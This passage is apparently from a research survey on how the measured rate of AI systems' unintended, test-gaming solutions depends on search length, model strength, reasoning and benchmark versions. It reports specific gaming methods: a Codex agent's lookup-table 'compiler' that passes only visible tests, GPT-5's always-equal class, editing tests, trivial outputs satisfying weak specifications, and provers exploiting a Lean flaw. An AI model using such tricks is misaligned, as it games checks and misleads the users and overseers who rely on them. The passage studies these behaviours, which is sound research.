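Suppose 10 of 100 theorems are misstated in a way that makes them easy to prove. Half of the attempts on those 10 succeed, compared with 1% of attempts on the other 90. With one attempt per theorem, about 85% of the proved theorems are misstated. This share falls to 15% with 100 attempts per theorem and 10% with 1,000. If the misstated theorems were instead harder to prove than the others, the share would rise with more attempts.

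A faulty specification may not make a task easier. Bursuc and colleagues reported separate results for FVAPPS, a set of Lean tasks whose specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of the FVAPPS tasks and 17.9% of the other Lean tasks, but Claude Opus 4.1 solved 6.1% of the FVAPPS tasks and 10.7% of the others. FVAPPS tasks also differ in other ways. For example, some require several functions.

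When the optimizer writes a program as well as a proof, more attempts could also change the share of unintended solutions within a single task. Bursuc and colleagues let the model change its program between attempts to make the proof easier. With the ascending-order specification, a model might begin with a real sort, fail to prove it correct, and return the empty list on its fourth attempt. Labelling accepted programs by the attempt that produced them would show whether this happens. The comparison should be between attempts at the same task, because programs accepted on later attempts come mostly from harder tasks.

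### Three reasons the rate can change

A longer search can raise the measured rate of unintended solutions in three different ways, and each calls for a different comparison.

| What happens | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Harder tasks enter the accepted set | the overall share against an average over a fixed list of tasks |
| The search finds more loopholes within a task | accepted candidates from early and late in the search, on the same task |
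| Selection favors candidates that fit the visible check | the returned candidate against a random one from the same search |

In the model fitted by Stroebl and colleagues, the entry of harder tasks accounts for the whole rise. It probably also contributes to the GPU kernel result, since a task can count as a false improvement only after its visible speed has improved. It is less likely to explain the SpecBench curves, because the gap is defined for every version of a program, including those that fail some visible tests. If every run contributes at every step, the mix of tasks stays the same.

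With independent draws, searching longer raises only unintended@k, as explained earlier. A search that uses feedback can also change the chance that the returned candidate is unintended, because it can build on a loophole it has found. The clearest case is Codex on the C compiler task. Codex compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looks up its input in the table and produces code that prints the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

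An earlier version from the same search was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE chose the lookup table instead because it scored higher on the visible tests. The search had already produced the better program, so a different selection rule could have returned it.

Selection can produce a gap between visible and hidden test scores even if no candidate contains a trick. Suppose a search produces 20 independent versions of a program, each of which handles 80% of all test cases correctly. If each version is scored on 59 visible tests, chance gives the scores a standard deviation of about 5 points. The best of the 20 will score about 90% on average but pass only 80% of hidden tests. With 100 versions, the best visible score is about 93%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 13 while the quality of the program stays the same. In most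 real searches, successive revisions resemble one another, so the effect would be smaller.

Selection can also reduce the rate of unintended solutions if it uses more information than the verifier. In the mathematics study by Wang and colleagues, the model that ranked solutions could read the reasoning as well as the final answer, and faulty reasoning was less common among its choices than under pass@N. To find out whether selection raises or lowers the rate in a given system, the experimenter has to save every version the search produces and run the reference check on all of them.

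## What happens when the model is stronger or reasons longer

A stronger model should be better both at writing the intended program and at finding gaps in tests and specifications, so the rate of unintended solutions could rise or fall. Stroebl et al. and Zhao et al. found fewer hidden failures among stronger models, but several other studies found that stronger models, or models that reason longer, exploit their tests more. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of tasks and the denominator each study uses to calculate its rate.

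### Ability, propensity and need

Three quantities determine how often a model returns an unintended solution. Need is how often the model fails to find an intended solution that the verifier accepts. Ability is how often it finds a loophole when it looks for one, and propensity is how often it uses a loophole it has found.

Let $c$ be the probability that the model finds an accepted, intended solution, so that need is $1-c$. Let $f$ be its ability and $u$ its propensity. If the model turns to loopholes only when it has no intended solution, the unintended rate per run is $(1-c)fu$, and the unintended share of accepted solutions is

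$$\frac{(1-c)fu}{c+(1-c)fu}.$$

Suppose a stronger model is three times as good at finding loopholes as a weaker one ($f$ = 0.6 instead of 0.2) but just as willing to use them ($u$ = 0.5 for both). It is also better at solving the tasks:

| Tasks | $c$, weaker | $c$, stronger | Unintended per run, weaker | Unintended per run, stronger | Share, weaker | Share, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
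| Ordinary | 0.30 | 0.80 | 7% | 6% | 19% | 7% |
| Hard | 0.02 | 0.10 | 10% | 27% | 83% | 73% |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 10% | 30% | 100% | 100% |

The stronger model looks three times as bad as the weaker one on impossible tasks, but its accepted solutions on ordinary tasks are much more trustworthy. Both results are correct, and neither comes from a difference in propensity.

Real models don't always try the intended solution first, but the formula still helps identify which of the three quantities an experiment varies.

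### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) sets $c$ to zero by altering tests so that they contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, a single test has a wrong expected value. For example, one problem asks how many integers from 10 to 20 are divisible by 3 and have as many even digits as odd ones. The answer is 2 (12 and 18), but the altered test has an expected value of 3. In the "conflicting" version, two tests have different expected values for the same input. The prompt tells the model to stop and report flawed tests, so any pass is a violation.

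The 349 tasks from SWE-bench involve fixing real bugs in large Python projects, and the 103 from LiveCodeBench are competition problems that need only a single file. The pass rates on the one-off SWE-bench tasks were 76% for GPT-5, 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4, and 39% for OpenAI's o3.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheat more, but note that the newer Claude models cheat less than Sonnet 3.7. In order of release, the five models' rates are 70%, 39%, 48%, 54% and 76%. Sonnet 3.7, the oldest, has the second-highest rate, so the rates rise with each release only among the other four. The conflicting version adds little support. GPT-5 passed 54% of its 349 tasks, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%, and gaps that small could easily be chance. The best support is that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, seldom passed.

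The ranking also depends on the harness. Claude models passed the conflicting tasks mostly by editing the tests, whereas GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. GPT-5 once wrote a class whose objects counted as equal to any string, so one value could match two different expected answers. Making the tests read-only blocks the edits but not this method. Editing a test is like changing the statement to be proved, which a formal proof harness can reject. A comparison of models that counts such edits may therefore be a poor guide to how they would exploit a specification they can't change.

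Changing only the prompt can greatly change a model's propensity. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed as many as 92% with a looser prompt, which told it only to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, and 1% with the strict prompt. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The prompts made no significant difference to performance on the original problems. The type of task also matters. With the strict prompt, GPT-5 passed 2.9% (3 of 103) of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 76% on SWE-bench. A rate for GPT-5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt and the type of task.

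Letting agents flag a task for human attention and stop also reduced unintended solutions. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the effect on Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

### Tests that a correct program can pass

Most of the problems in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) have a correct solution that passes the tests. The benchmark, first released in November 2025, uses 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and gives the agent a file of visible tests that it can read or edit. Of these problems, 145 are unambiguous, and nine are ambiguous because their tests reject some correct answers or contain errors.

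When all models used the same harness, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had by far the highest rate of reward hacking on unambiguous problems. On ambiguous ones, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell on both types of problem as accuracy rose. Across all developers, the rate showed no significant trend over time.

The comparison includes three 2026 models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. However, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ran at medium reasoning effort, while earlier OpenAI reasoning models ran at high effort and earlier Claude reasoning models had 32,000 tokens for thinking. If more reasoning leads to more exploits, this difference could explain part of the decline. Gabor and colleagues also caution that newer models solve more problems on a fixed benchmark and so have less need to cheat there, but they may now cheat on harder tasks instead.

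They also ran coding agents made by three developers and had people review any suspicious solutions. We can calculate the unintended share from their breakdown of the unambiguous problems. The "wrong" column counts programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, plus three that passed every test using a shortcut that doesn't work in general.

| Agent | Correct, intended solutions | Passed visible tests | Of these, wrong | Wrong per run | Unintended share |
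|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 77% | 114 | 2 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | 92 | 1 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 42% | 70 | 9 | 6.2% | 12.9% |

The least accurate agent had the highest share, as expected if need matters. But three agents and twelve wrong programs are too few to distinguish an effect of need from a difference between developers.

Codex, running GPT-5, failed to solve 33 of the unambiguous problems and stored test answers in its program on only one of them. It did so on four of the nine ambiguous problems. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the difference suggests that a model's tendency to exploit tests depends on whether the problem is too hard or the tests are faulty. A rate measured on impossible tasks may therefore greatly overstate the rate on tasks that are only hard.

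Gabor and colleagues also question whether every violation on an impossible task is bad. Correcting a wrong test breaks the instructions, but a user might well want it.

### More reasoning

Longer reasoning could reduce exploits by giving the model time to reconsider its first impulse, or increase them if the model works out what the evaluator checks. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested both possibilities in eight settings. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, an agent has to summarize several articles, one of which is missing, and the grading script checks only the format. Two settings use LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong test.

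All six models tested, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had a higher average exploit rate at high reasoning effort than at low. For three of the models, the low and high effort levels were 2,480 and 16,000 tokens. The other three used levels defined by their developers. The error bars overlapped for three of the six models, which does not rule out a real difference. If effort made no difference and the models were independent, all six would change in the same direction 3% of the time. Since every model faced the same eight settings, the evidence is weaker than that figure implies.

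The effect of more reasoning varies by model and setting. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploits. In the sales setting, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. The two Claude models had their highest exploit rates, or tied for highest, with reasoning turned off completely, so exploit rates do not rise steadily with the amount of reasoning.

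In at least half of the settings, including the programming ones, no faithful solution can pass, so extra reasoning can't help by finding one. The study shows that reasoning weakly raises the exploit rate when the model can't succeed otherwise. On ordinary tasks, more reasoning could still lower the share of unintended solutions.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a larger effect from reinforcement learning. They compared four pairs of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek V3 and R1. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first to reason. The second model had a higher exploit rate in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average relative increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of the increase reflects ability, because the earlier models often could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to exploit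 anything. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the increase comes from a greater willingness to exploit.

### Harder tasks

A direct way to vary how much an agent needs a loophole is to make the task harder while leaving the loophole unchanged. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* does this with three puzzles, allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks in Tower of Hanoi, and shuffling the tiles more in a sliding-tile game. At every difficulty level, the agent can find a file containing the solution or exploit a planted bug, and the software records whether it does.

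The exploit rate rose steadily with difficulty for most of the five models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each combination of model, puzzle and level had only ten games, which gives each rate a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, so the pattern across combinations is more convincing than any single rate.

Zhong and colleagues found the reverse. The harder a SWE-bench task was in its original form, the less often models passed its impossible version. The two results are compatible. No one can solve an impossible task as intended, so making it harder doesn't increase the need for an unintended solution. It can make an unintended solution harder to produce, though, because an agent trying to pass one wrong test usually still has to understand a large codebase and pass the other tests. In the puzzles, however, reading the solution file takes no more skill when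 the puzzle is hard.

The same paper ranks twelve models on 21 games. Their average exploit rates range from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A natural measure of a model's strength is the proportion of games it wins without an exploit. The correlation between this proportion and the exploit rate is 0.33, which is weak for twelve models, and it drops to 0.08 without Gemma 4, which won the fewest games. Strength measured this way barely predicts how often a model uses the planted exploits.

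### Stronger models writing formal specifications

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* uses Frama-C to check C programs against specifications written in the language ACSL. The model receives a requirement in English and a program that may be wrong, and writes the specification. If the program is wrong, a faithful specification should make verification fail. The study used 903 wrong programs and 500 correct ones, all originally written by people. It judged faithfulness on the wrong programs by turning each specification into runtime checks and running them on up to 40 test cases.

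| | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid syntax, of 903 specifications | 54.3% | 56.8% | 80.5% |
| Faithful, of all 903 | 24.6% | 24.3% | 26.0% |
| Faithful, of valid ones | 45.3% | 42.7% | 32.3% |
| Faithful, of valid ones that the checks could classify | 54.4% | 55.2% | 55.4% |
| Wrong programs verified, of 903 | 83 | 69 | 33 |
| Correct programs verified, of 500 | 73 | 78 | 126 |
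| Share of verified programs that are wrong | 53% | 47% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 wrote many more valid specifications than the other models but only slightly more that were faithful, so its faithful fraction of valid specifications was the lowest. This is largely because its specifications were more complex and the checks could not classify 42% of the valid ones. If unclassified specifications are excluded, as in the fourth row, the three models' fractions are nearly equal. The unclassified specifications might be faithful more or less often than the rest, so we can't tell from any of these three denominators whether GPT-5.5 is more faithful.

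The last row combines the study's results for wrong and correct programs to give the unintended share under a formal verifier. This share requires no judgment of faithfulness, and it is much lower for GPT-5.5. Frama-C verified fewer of the wrong programs against GPT-5.5's specifications but more of the correct ones, so the specifications were not simply harder to prove.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. The exact shares depend on the benchmark's mix of wrong and correct programs, and no model was searching for a program that exploits the specification. The experimenters also turned reasoning off, so they didn't test the effect of longer reasoning.

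Feedback from Frama-C helped the two weaker models more than it helped GPT-5.5. In a two-stage version of the task, repairs increased the number of faithful specifications for wrong programs from 220 to 291 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 204 to 257 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the number fell from 256 to 251 for GPT-5.5. When the program is wrong, a failed proof may be the right outcome, and a model that keeps repairing its specification may fit it to the faulty code.

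### Reinforcement learning against a proof checker

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used Dafny's verdict as the reward for training a model with 7 billion parameters. A program scored 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled. The average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Given the partial credit, that peak implies that between 53% and 58% of the programs verified.

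Some of this improvement came from weak specifications. One task described a packing problem, but its postcondition required only that the result be at least zero. The trained model returned 0, and Dafny accepted it. In another task, the specification included a function that calculated the required farm area, and the model called it. Tan treats both as specification hacking. Only the first is an unintended solution by the definition used here, because the function called in the second returns the right area.

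Tan defines a hack rate as the fraction of verified programs that change the specification or use a forbidden construct such as `assume false`. The program that returns 0 does neither, so it would count as a success under this measure. The diagnosis instead relies on reading the outputs for five held-out tasks at each checkpoint. That is enough to show that the problem occurs, but not to measure how its frequency changed during training.

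Tan then selected 1,149 tasks from a larger set, using a language model's ratings to remove weak or revealing specifications. Tan also trained a model that could revise its program after error messages. The proportion verified rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The smaller gain fits the idea that weak specifications had inflated the first result, but the tasks and the training procedure also changed.

### Why the signs disagree

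The table gives the direction in which each measured rate moves as the dose increases. It also covers task difficulty, which changes need.

| Study | Dose | Verifier | Label | Denominator | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | model | altered tests | any pass | all runs, on impossible tasks | mixed: up from o3 to GPT-5, down from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to later Claude models |
| Gabor and colleagues | model | visible tests | language-model judge | all runs | down among Anthropic reasoning models |
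| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | reasoning effort | tests, scripts and other scores | fixed rule for each setting | all runs, many on impossible tasks | weakly up |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | reinforcement learning | same | same | same | up |
| *Hack-Verifiable Environments* | model | game rules | use of a planted exploit | all series of three games | no clear trend |
| *Hack-Verifiable Environments* | task difficulty | game rules | use of a planted exploit | all games | up for most models |
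| *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* | model | Frama-C | program known to be wrong | verified programs | down |
| Tan | reinforcement learning | Dafny | reading a few outputs | none | unmeasured |

A stronger model can look worse on impossible tasks and better on ordinary ones because of the denominator used. Stroebl and colleagues divided by accepted solutions, so every additional correct program lowered the share. Impossible tasks have no correct programs, so the rate can reflect only ability and propensity. The denominator can also change the size of a difference without reversing it. Gabor and colleagues note that 4.2% of Claude Code's runs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, or 8.7% of the runs that passed the visible tests. The figures for Codex are 1.4% and 1.8%, so Claude Code's rate is three times as high among all runs and about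 five times as high among runs that passed the visible tests.

Other disagreements would remain even if every study used the same denominator. Zhong and colleagues counted OpenAI and Claude models in the same way and still found opposite trends, which suggests that developers' training affects propensity separately from capability. Task difficulty has opposite effects because harder puzzles increase a model's need for an unintended solution, while harder impossible tasks reduce its ability to find one. Changing the prompt cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on the same tasks and tests, with the same denominator.

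## Comparing tools of different generations

Two papers from different years may report unintended-solution rates for the same named benchmark under different conditions. The newer tool often ran against a newer verifier, on a revised set of tasks and with a larger budget. A tool generation is a tool together with its verifier, tasks and budget. If the share of unintended solutions differs between two generations, the cause could be a stronger optimizer or a change in any of these conditions.

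### A better tool with a worse total

Suppose an old tool and a new one each attempt 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. The table shows how many of the solutions the verifier accepted were unintended.

| Tasks | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 of 80 (5%) | 3 of 100 (3%) |
| Hard | 8 of 20 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| All | 12 of 100 (12%) | 33 of 200 (16.5%) |

The new tool has a lower unintended share than the old tool on both easy and hard tasks, but a higher share overall. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. It occurs because hard tasks make up half of the new tool's accepted solutions but only a fifth of the old tool's, and both tools produce unintended solutions much more often on hard tasks.

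Giving both tools the same mix of tasks removes the reversal. If easy and hard tasks count equally, the shares are 22.5% for the old tool and 16.5% for the new one. With the old tool's mix of 80 to 20, they are 12% and 8.4%. The new tool does better under any weighting because it does better on both kinds of task. If each tool had been better on a different kind, the weights could have determined which tool did better overall, so the results for each kind are worth reporting separately as well.

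The division into easy and hard tasks should come from outside the comparison, such as from a third model's acceptance rate. Even then, difficulty varies within each group. The 20 hard tasks that the old tool solved are probably among the easiest of the 100, so comparing 40% with 30% likely understates the new tool's advantage.

### Benchmarks that change under the same name

PutnamBench consists of problems from an American undergraduate mathematics competition, translated into Lean. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported their prover's score out of 658 problems, next to published scores for two older provers on an earlier version of the benchmark, which had 644. They tested their prover on only 649 of the 658 problems, because the other nine didn't work with their version of Lean.

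A few extra problems make little difference, but changes to the problem statements can matter more. miniF2F, a set of 488 mathematics problems, many from competitions, exists in several versions with different corrections. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that papers often do not specify which version they used. The researchers' automatic checks proved 13 faults in a November 2023 copy of one popular version, but only 6 in the current copy. Two tools tested a year apart on "miniF2F" may therefore have had to prove different theorems.

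Their June 2026 audit covered five Lean benchmarks in 13 variants. The checks flag patterns that often cause mistakes, such as subtracting natural numbers, where Lean makes 2 − 3 equal to 0. They produced 4,833 warnings, and 398 of these came with a machine-checked certificate of a fault, such as a counterexample or a set of assumptions that nothing can satisfy.

Neither number is an error rate, because one statement can trigger several warnings and the audit counted variants separately even when they share statements. For example, two miniF2F variants contain the same statements split differently into training and test sets, and each contributed 74 warnings. The certified faults are also unevenly spread, with 208 of the 398 in ProverBench, which has only 325 problems.

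Faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 statements that were unprovable because of a certified fault. Neither prover solved any of them, but on corrected versions, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. When a statement is weaker than the original problem, however, correcting it makes it harder to prove. In ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, repairing weakened statements lowered the pass rates of the tested provers.

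Both kinds of repair tend to lower the unintended share, though they have opposite effects on the pass rate. Repairing an unprovable statement can only add intended proofs, since the statement had no accepted proofs before, while repairing a weakened statement removes unintended ones. A newer tool tested on a repaired benchmark may therefore have a lower unintended share even if it is no better than an older tool.

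### Five provers on the same faulty statements

Ospanov and colleagues tested five provers on the original and corrected miniF2F, with 32 attempts per problem. They classified 45 of the 244 original test statements as "excessively simplified", meaning that the Lean version is significantly easier than the competition problem. A proof of such a statement is an unintended solution. Another 40 were "simplified" to a lesser degree. The shares below are calculated from their results, and the provers are listed roughly in order of release.

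| Prover | Original statements proved | Excessively simplified ones among them | Unintended share | Share if "simplified" ones also count | Proved after correction, of the 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 122 | 21 | 17% | 41% | 10 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 142 | 33 | 23% | 44% | 13 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 159 | 33 | 21% | 40% | 24 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 179 | 37 | 21% | 41% | 27 |
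| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 200 | 42 | 21% | 40% | 36 |

The number of statements proved rises from 122 to 200, but the share stays close to 21% for the last four provers. The share is stable because of the benchmark, where each proof's label depends only on the statement. A prover that proved all 244 statements would have a share of 18%, and no improvement in proving could lower it further.

Correcting the faulty statements revealed a difference between Goedel-Prover-SFT and Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B, shown in the last column. Each proved 33 of the 45 excessively simplified statements, but after correction Goedel-Prover-SFT proved 13 and Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B proved 24. Part of this difference might come from the verifier, since Goedel-Prover-SFT ran on Lean 4.9.0 and Kimina's prover on Lean 4.17.0.

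### Verifier faults and the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs

A newer version of a verifier may reject invalid proofs that an older one accepted. In April 2025, Ren and colleagues reported that the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 49 PutnamBench problems, and that the 7-billion-parameter version solved 13 that the larger one did not. They presented this as a skill the smaller model had discovered through reinforcement learning, and pointed to a technique that it used often and the larger model did not.

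According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a flaw in Lean. They include one proof of a miniF2F problem and two PutnamBench proofs from the 7B model. The flaw let Lean report success on theorems its kernel had never checked. Lean's developers have since fixed it. *Prover Agent* (2025) takes its figures for the prover from a second version of DeepSeek's report, which it describes as corrected.

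Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, show how much such a flaw can distort a comparison. They compared two search methods on PutnamBench, using DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B with the same version of Lean and the same numbers of attempts. One method sampled proofs independently, and the other was a tree search that used Lean's verdicts to decide which proof plans to develop. They then had Lean list the assumptions behind every accepted proof and removed any that depended on Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

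| Prover | Method | Attempts | Accepted | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | independent | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | independent | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| DeepSeek | tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| DeepSeek | tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |
| Goedel | independent | 32 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Goedel | independent | 128 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Goedel | tree search | 32 | 26 | 0 | 26 |
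| Goedel | tree search | 128 | 36 | 0 | 36 |

With tree search and 128 attempts, DeepSeek's prover appears to beat Goedel's by 44 to 36, but it loses by 25 to 36 after the audit.

The table also has results from a formal proof checker at two search lengths, which the studies of longer searches lacked. Going from 32 to 128 independent attempts doubled the number of flawed proofs accepted but added only one other accepted proof, so the flawed share rose from 31% to 44%. With tree search, the share barely changed, from 41% to 43%. These are single runs with few accepted proofs, and Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the counts to the search method. The results also concern a faulty check rather than gaps in specifications.

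Lean accepted no flawed proofs from the same prover on the other three benchmarks. On one set of 200 physics problems, the suspicious pattern appeared only in attempts at one problem, and Lean rejected all of those attempts. A tool's rate of flawed proofs can therefore vary by benchmark even with the same verifier.

More flaws have been found since. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described one that the security firm had found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The flaw was outside the kernel and affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. It was detectable because Lean's list of assumptions for the false proof contained an extra entry. Experimenters who keep an old version of Lean so that their results stay comparable also keep its flaws, so they should check that list for every accepted proof.

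### What a small model's discovery shows

The DeepSeek case shows that the strongest optimizer available is not always the one that finds a flaw. One attempt may have triggered the flaw by accident, and reinforcement learning then made such attempts more common. The small model may also have gained more from the flaw, because it could solve fewer problems by ordinary means.

But the case does not show that small models exploit verifiers more than large ones. Vamshi and Yang audited the accepted proofs of two other small provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7B version of Kimina-Prover, and found none that depended on the placeholder. If chance events early in training determine whether a model learns to use a flaw, then estimating the effect of size would require training several models of each size, not just one, against the same flawed verifier.

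The original results contained a warning sign. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the 7B model solved 23 PutnamBench problems when it wrote proofs directly and 11 when it reasoned first, while the 671B model solved 16 writing proofs directly. On the other benchmarks Ren and colleagues used, reasoning helped the small model and the large model was ahead. When a normally weaker setting does better on one benchmark, researchers should audit the accepted proofs before crediting the model with a new skill.

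### Budgets and training data

Published scores often come with different budgets. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) lists several for PutnamBench:

| Prover | Attempts | Revises failed proofs | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 32 | no | 22 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 1,024 | no | 47 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32 | no | 43 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32 | yes | 57 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 184 | yes | 86 |

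Goedel-Prover-V2, the newer tool, solves 43 problems with 32 attempts and no revision, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek's prover solves under the same conditions. DeepSeek's prover solves 47 with more attempts, so comparing 43 with 47 would rank the older tool first. Letting a prover revise each failed proof also increases the computation used in 32 attempts.

Unequal budgets also distort the unintended share. Extra draws bring harder tasks into the accepted set, which alone could give a new tool with a larger budget a higher share than an old one.

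Newer models are also more likely to have seen the benchmark in training. Ren and colleagues trained on the validation half of miniF2F and kept the test half for evaluation, but other overlaps can be harder to identify. Ospanov and colleagues found indirect evidence that models specialized in translating problems into Lean may have trained on the original benchmark. Human reviewers judged 79.5% of the Kimina translator's first attempts correct on the corrected test set, down from 88.1% on the original. For o4-mini, a general-purpose model, the figure rose from 46.3% to 51.6%.

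Such exposure could raise or lower the rate of unintended solutions. For example, a faulty sorting specification may accept the empty list because it doesn't require the output to be a permutation of the input. A model that has seen this solution accepted may return it immediately, while a model that has seen the corrected specification may sort the list even when the requirement is missing.

Developers can also train a model to avoid exploits that have become public. If a new model never uses a published Lean flaw, it may have learned to avoid only that flaw and may still exploit others. The decline that Gabor and colleagues found among Anthropic's reasoning models could partly reflect such training. To test for this, an experimenter can write new tasks after both models have finished training, delete a clause from each specification, and compare the models' unintended-solution rates on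 these tasks with their rates on the public benchmark.

### Labels that became stricter

The rules for rejecting a solution can also change between studies. DafnyBench is a set of 782 Dafny programs with their proof hints removed. Models have to restore the hints without changing the program, but they sometimes change it to make the proof easier. In one case, a model changed the starting value of a variable from `a+1` to `a`. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) says that the benchmark's original checks missed some of these changes, so earlier scores were too high. DafnyPro's check removes the hints from the model's answer and requires the rest to match the original program exactly.

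They also found that 70 of the 782 programs did not compile, because the process that removed the hints had damaged them. Repairing these programs raised the proportion verified by about 4 percentage points for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The stricter check lowers scores and the repairs raise them, so the 86% they report for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is not directly comparable with results from the original DafnyBench study, which used older models, including Claude 3 Opus.

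A stricter check can also make unintended solutions appear more common. If 10% of accepted solutions are unintended for both an old tool and a new one, but the old study's check caught 40% of them and the new study's catches 90%, the published rates will be 4% and 9%. Definitions can also have a large effect. In the miniF2F results, broadening the definition to count "simplified" statements as well as excessively simplified ones roughly doubles every prover's share.

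### Running the old and new tools together

The best way to deal with these differences is to rerun both tools under the same conditions. Vamshi and Yang did this for the methods they compared, using a single version of Lean and its mathematics library, whereas Ren and colleagues took most of their baselines from other papers.

A single set of conditions can still favor one tool. A model trained on an older Lean library may use names that no longer exist, so a new version of Lean could reject its correct proofs. A crossed design avoids relying on one choice by running each tool under every combination of old and new conditions. With two tools, two benchmark versions, two verifier versions and two budgets, there are 16 combinations, but most of them are cheap:

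| What varies | New candidates needed? |
|---|---|
| Tool | yes |
| Benchmark version | yes, for tasks whose statements changed |
| Verifier version | no, both versions can check the same candidates |
| Number of attempts | no, the smaller budget is a subset of the larger |

Four batches of candidates are therefore enough for all 16 combinations, provided the attempts are independent. If the tool revises its work in response to the verifier's messages, each verifier version needs its own runs.

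Every tool needs to be tested under every condition because a change can affect one tool and not another. An experimenter who measured the Lean flaw's effect only on Goedel's prover would have concluded that the flaw made no difference.

The results should then cover two sets of tasks. The first is the tasks that both tools solve, where the shares are directly comparable, but these tasks are easier than average. The second is all tasks, where the experimenter can divide the number of unintended solutions by the number of tasks attempted. In the example at the start of this section, that gives 12 of 200 (6%) for the old tool and 33 of 200 (16.5%) for the new one. The new tool returns more unintended solutions, but it also returns more intended ones (167 compared with 88). Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm an unintended solution does.

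Finally, the experimenter should label both tools' accepted solutions together, using the blind review procedure described earlier. In Lean, outdated library names can reveal which tool is older, so a script should replace them where possible.

### When an old tool cannot be rerun

Companies withdraw old models, and some research tools no longer run on current systems. What researchers can still learn about these models and tools depends on what the original experimenters saved.

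If the old tool's candidates were saved, including the rejected ones, other researchers can recheck and relabel them by current standards. This is nearly as good as a rerun, except that it can't show how the old tool would have done on new tasks or with a larger budget. With only the accepted candidates, researchers can recalculate the unintended share but can't determine what a different verifier would have accepted.

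In theorem proving, even a list of solved problems is useful. Researchers can audit the statements later and use the results to classify the old proofs as intended or unintended solutions, except for proofs that relied on a verifier fault. This does not work when the tool also writes a program, because the same specification can then have both intended and unintended solutions.

If only the total number of proofs is known, an audit of the benchmark can still put limits on the share that are unintended. For example, if we knew only that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL proved 122 of the 244 miniF2F test statements, and that 45 of the 244 were excessively simplified, its unintended share could be anywhere from 0 to 37%. The measured share was 17%, but this range is too wide to show whether the prover did better or worse than the later ones, whose shares were between 21% and 23%.

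Another option is to find a second tool from the old study that still runs, such as a model with public weights, and test it under the new conditions. The difference between its old and new results gives only a rough estimate of how much the conditions matter, because the same change can affect two tools very differently, as the Lean flaw showed.

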